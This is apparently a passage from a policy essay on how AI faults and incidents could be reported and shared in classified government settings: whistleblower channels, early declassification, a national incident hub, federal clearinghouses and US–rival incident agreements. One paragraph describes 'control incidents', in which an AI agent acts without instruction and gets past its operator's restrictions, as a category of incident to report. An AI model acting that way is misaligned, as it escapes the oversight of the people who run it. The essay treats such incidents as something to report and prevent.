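In May 2012 two F-22 pilots appeared on CBS's *60 Minutes* and said they no longer felt safe in the aircraft because pilots were running short of oxygen in flight. A congressman had helped them get whistleblower protection. They could go on television because they weren't revealing classified information. The Air Force later traced much of the problem to a valve in the pilots' pressure vests.

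An intelligence employee whose concern involves classified information has fewer options. Under a 1998 law, the employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Later rules ban retaliation, including revoking the employee's security clearance. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had judged urgent and credible. Congress received it about three weeks after the deadline, and only after the inspector general had told the committees it existed.

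That channel suits serious abuses better than software defects. An urgent concern must involve something like a flagrant problem or a violation of law, and an analyst who found one wrong date might reasonably doubt that it qualified. The channel also ends with Congress, which can't fix a model. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would protect people at AI companies who report dangers to federal officials or Congress. Congress had apparently not passed it by early December 2026. The House's draft defence bill also includes a protected channel, but only within the Pentagon.

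Setting early declassification dates might release more lessons than other methods and require less courage from officials. Obama's order on classification lets the official who first classifies a document choose "a specific date or event" for declassification. A fault report could therefore become public when the developer ships a fix, or after 90 days, without any change in the law. The official could still keep the target and source secret by putting them in a separate document with a later date. Few officials will choose an early date unprompted, since the default of ten years is easier to defend if something goes wrong. The Pentagon could prompt them by writing a shorter default for AI faults into its classification guides.

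#### A national hub

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incidents at NIST, the standards agency. Companies, researchers and the public could report anonymously or confidentially. Only the government would see sensitive details of AI systems, and everyone else would get a less detailed version. Companies that agreed to share a redacted account of their own incidents would get fuller or earlier access to reports from others. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. It is meant to give the government information from others, but it could also publish tear-lines (versions with the secrets removed) from classified programs if those programs had to send it their reports.

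The Trump administration has built something similar for ordinary software, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it and that it takes in flaws people have found using AI. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the distribution of patches, so *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, was too harsh when it complained in June that the order said nothing about how such flaws would reach defenders. The order doesn't specify whether the NSA must send in the flaws it finds, and the clearinghouse doesn't collect the mistakes of AI models.

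In October NIST, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices that come closer. As Hoefer describes them, they cover near misses and "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and gets past its operator's restrictions. Developers can report both to the three agencies. They should also keep logs that are hard to alter, and find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. These are good habits for any program, classified or not. But the practices apply to the training and evaluation of advanced agents, and a model that gets a date wrong while following its instructions has not caused a control incident.

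Whether this develops into a full hub depends partly on the White House's Super Intelligence Force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's warning to companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That tone could discourage the candour NASA's system depends on. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated article on the website of the software vendor Emergent, reports that the force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This would resemble the FAA's waiver, but a vendor's article is weak evidence of government policy.

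According to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), the force's recommendations will reportedly cover how people report AI incidents. They are due early in 2027. The force's chair, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence and can revise the tear-line directive. He could extend it to shared AI flaws and allow requests from outside the intelligence agencies without waiting for Congress. Because he heads those agencies, he would also hear the objections to these changes.

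#### Sharing with a rival

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Its model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years in which their ships and aircraft had harassed and sometimes hit each other. The agreement set rules for manoeuvring, a way for the two navies to report incidents to each other, and yearly meetings to discuss them. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement survived some of the worst years of the Cold War. Naval officers ran it with little publicity, so neither side felt much need to defend its pride.

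Under a similar agreement for drones, one side could tell the other that an aircraft had crossed a border because of a fault and not on anyone's orders. That might prevent a war. It would do less to help outsiders correct the fault, because a government can admit that a drone malfunctioned without explaining the cause. A rival might also suspect that the drone's owner was blaming software for a deliberate probe. The 1972 agreement worked partly because both crews had seen the same near-collision and could bring photographs to the meeting, whereas at most one side would see an error inside an intelligence database.

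*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that a workshop held by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group also recommended sharing incidents. The paper argues that safety research is separate enough from performance research that developers can share their safety work without giving away their performance work. This is true of many faults in the public versions of models, and companies could share information about those faults even if their governments wouldn't. It is less true of a weapon, because a list of its failures also shows how to defeat it.

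No government has signed an agreement like the one Horowitz and Scharre proposed. Since 2023, more than 50 countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military AI. Those countries are supposed to test their systems and be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, but they don't have to report failures to each other. China hasn't endorsed the declaration. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a further, non-binding declaration, but the United States and China declined.
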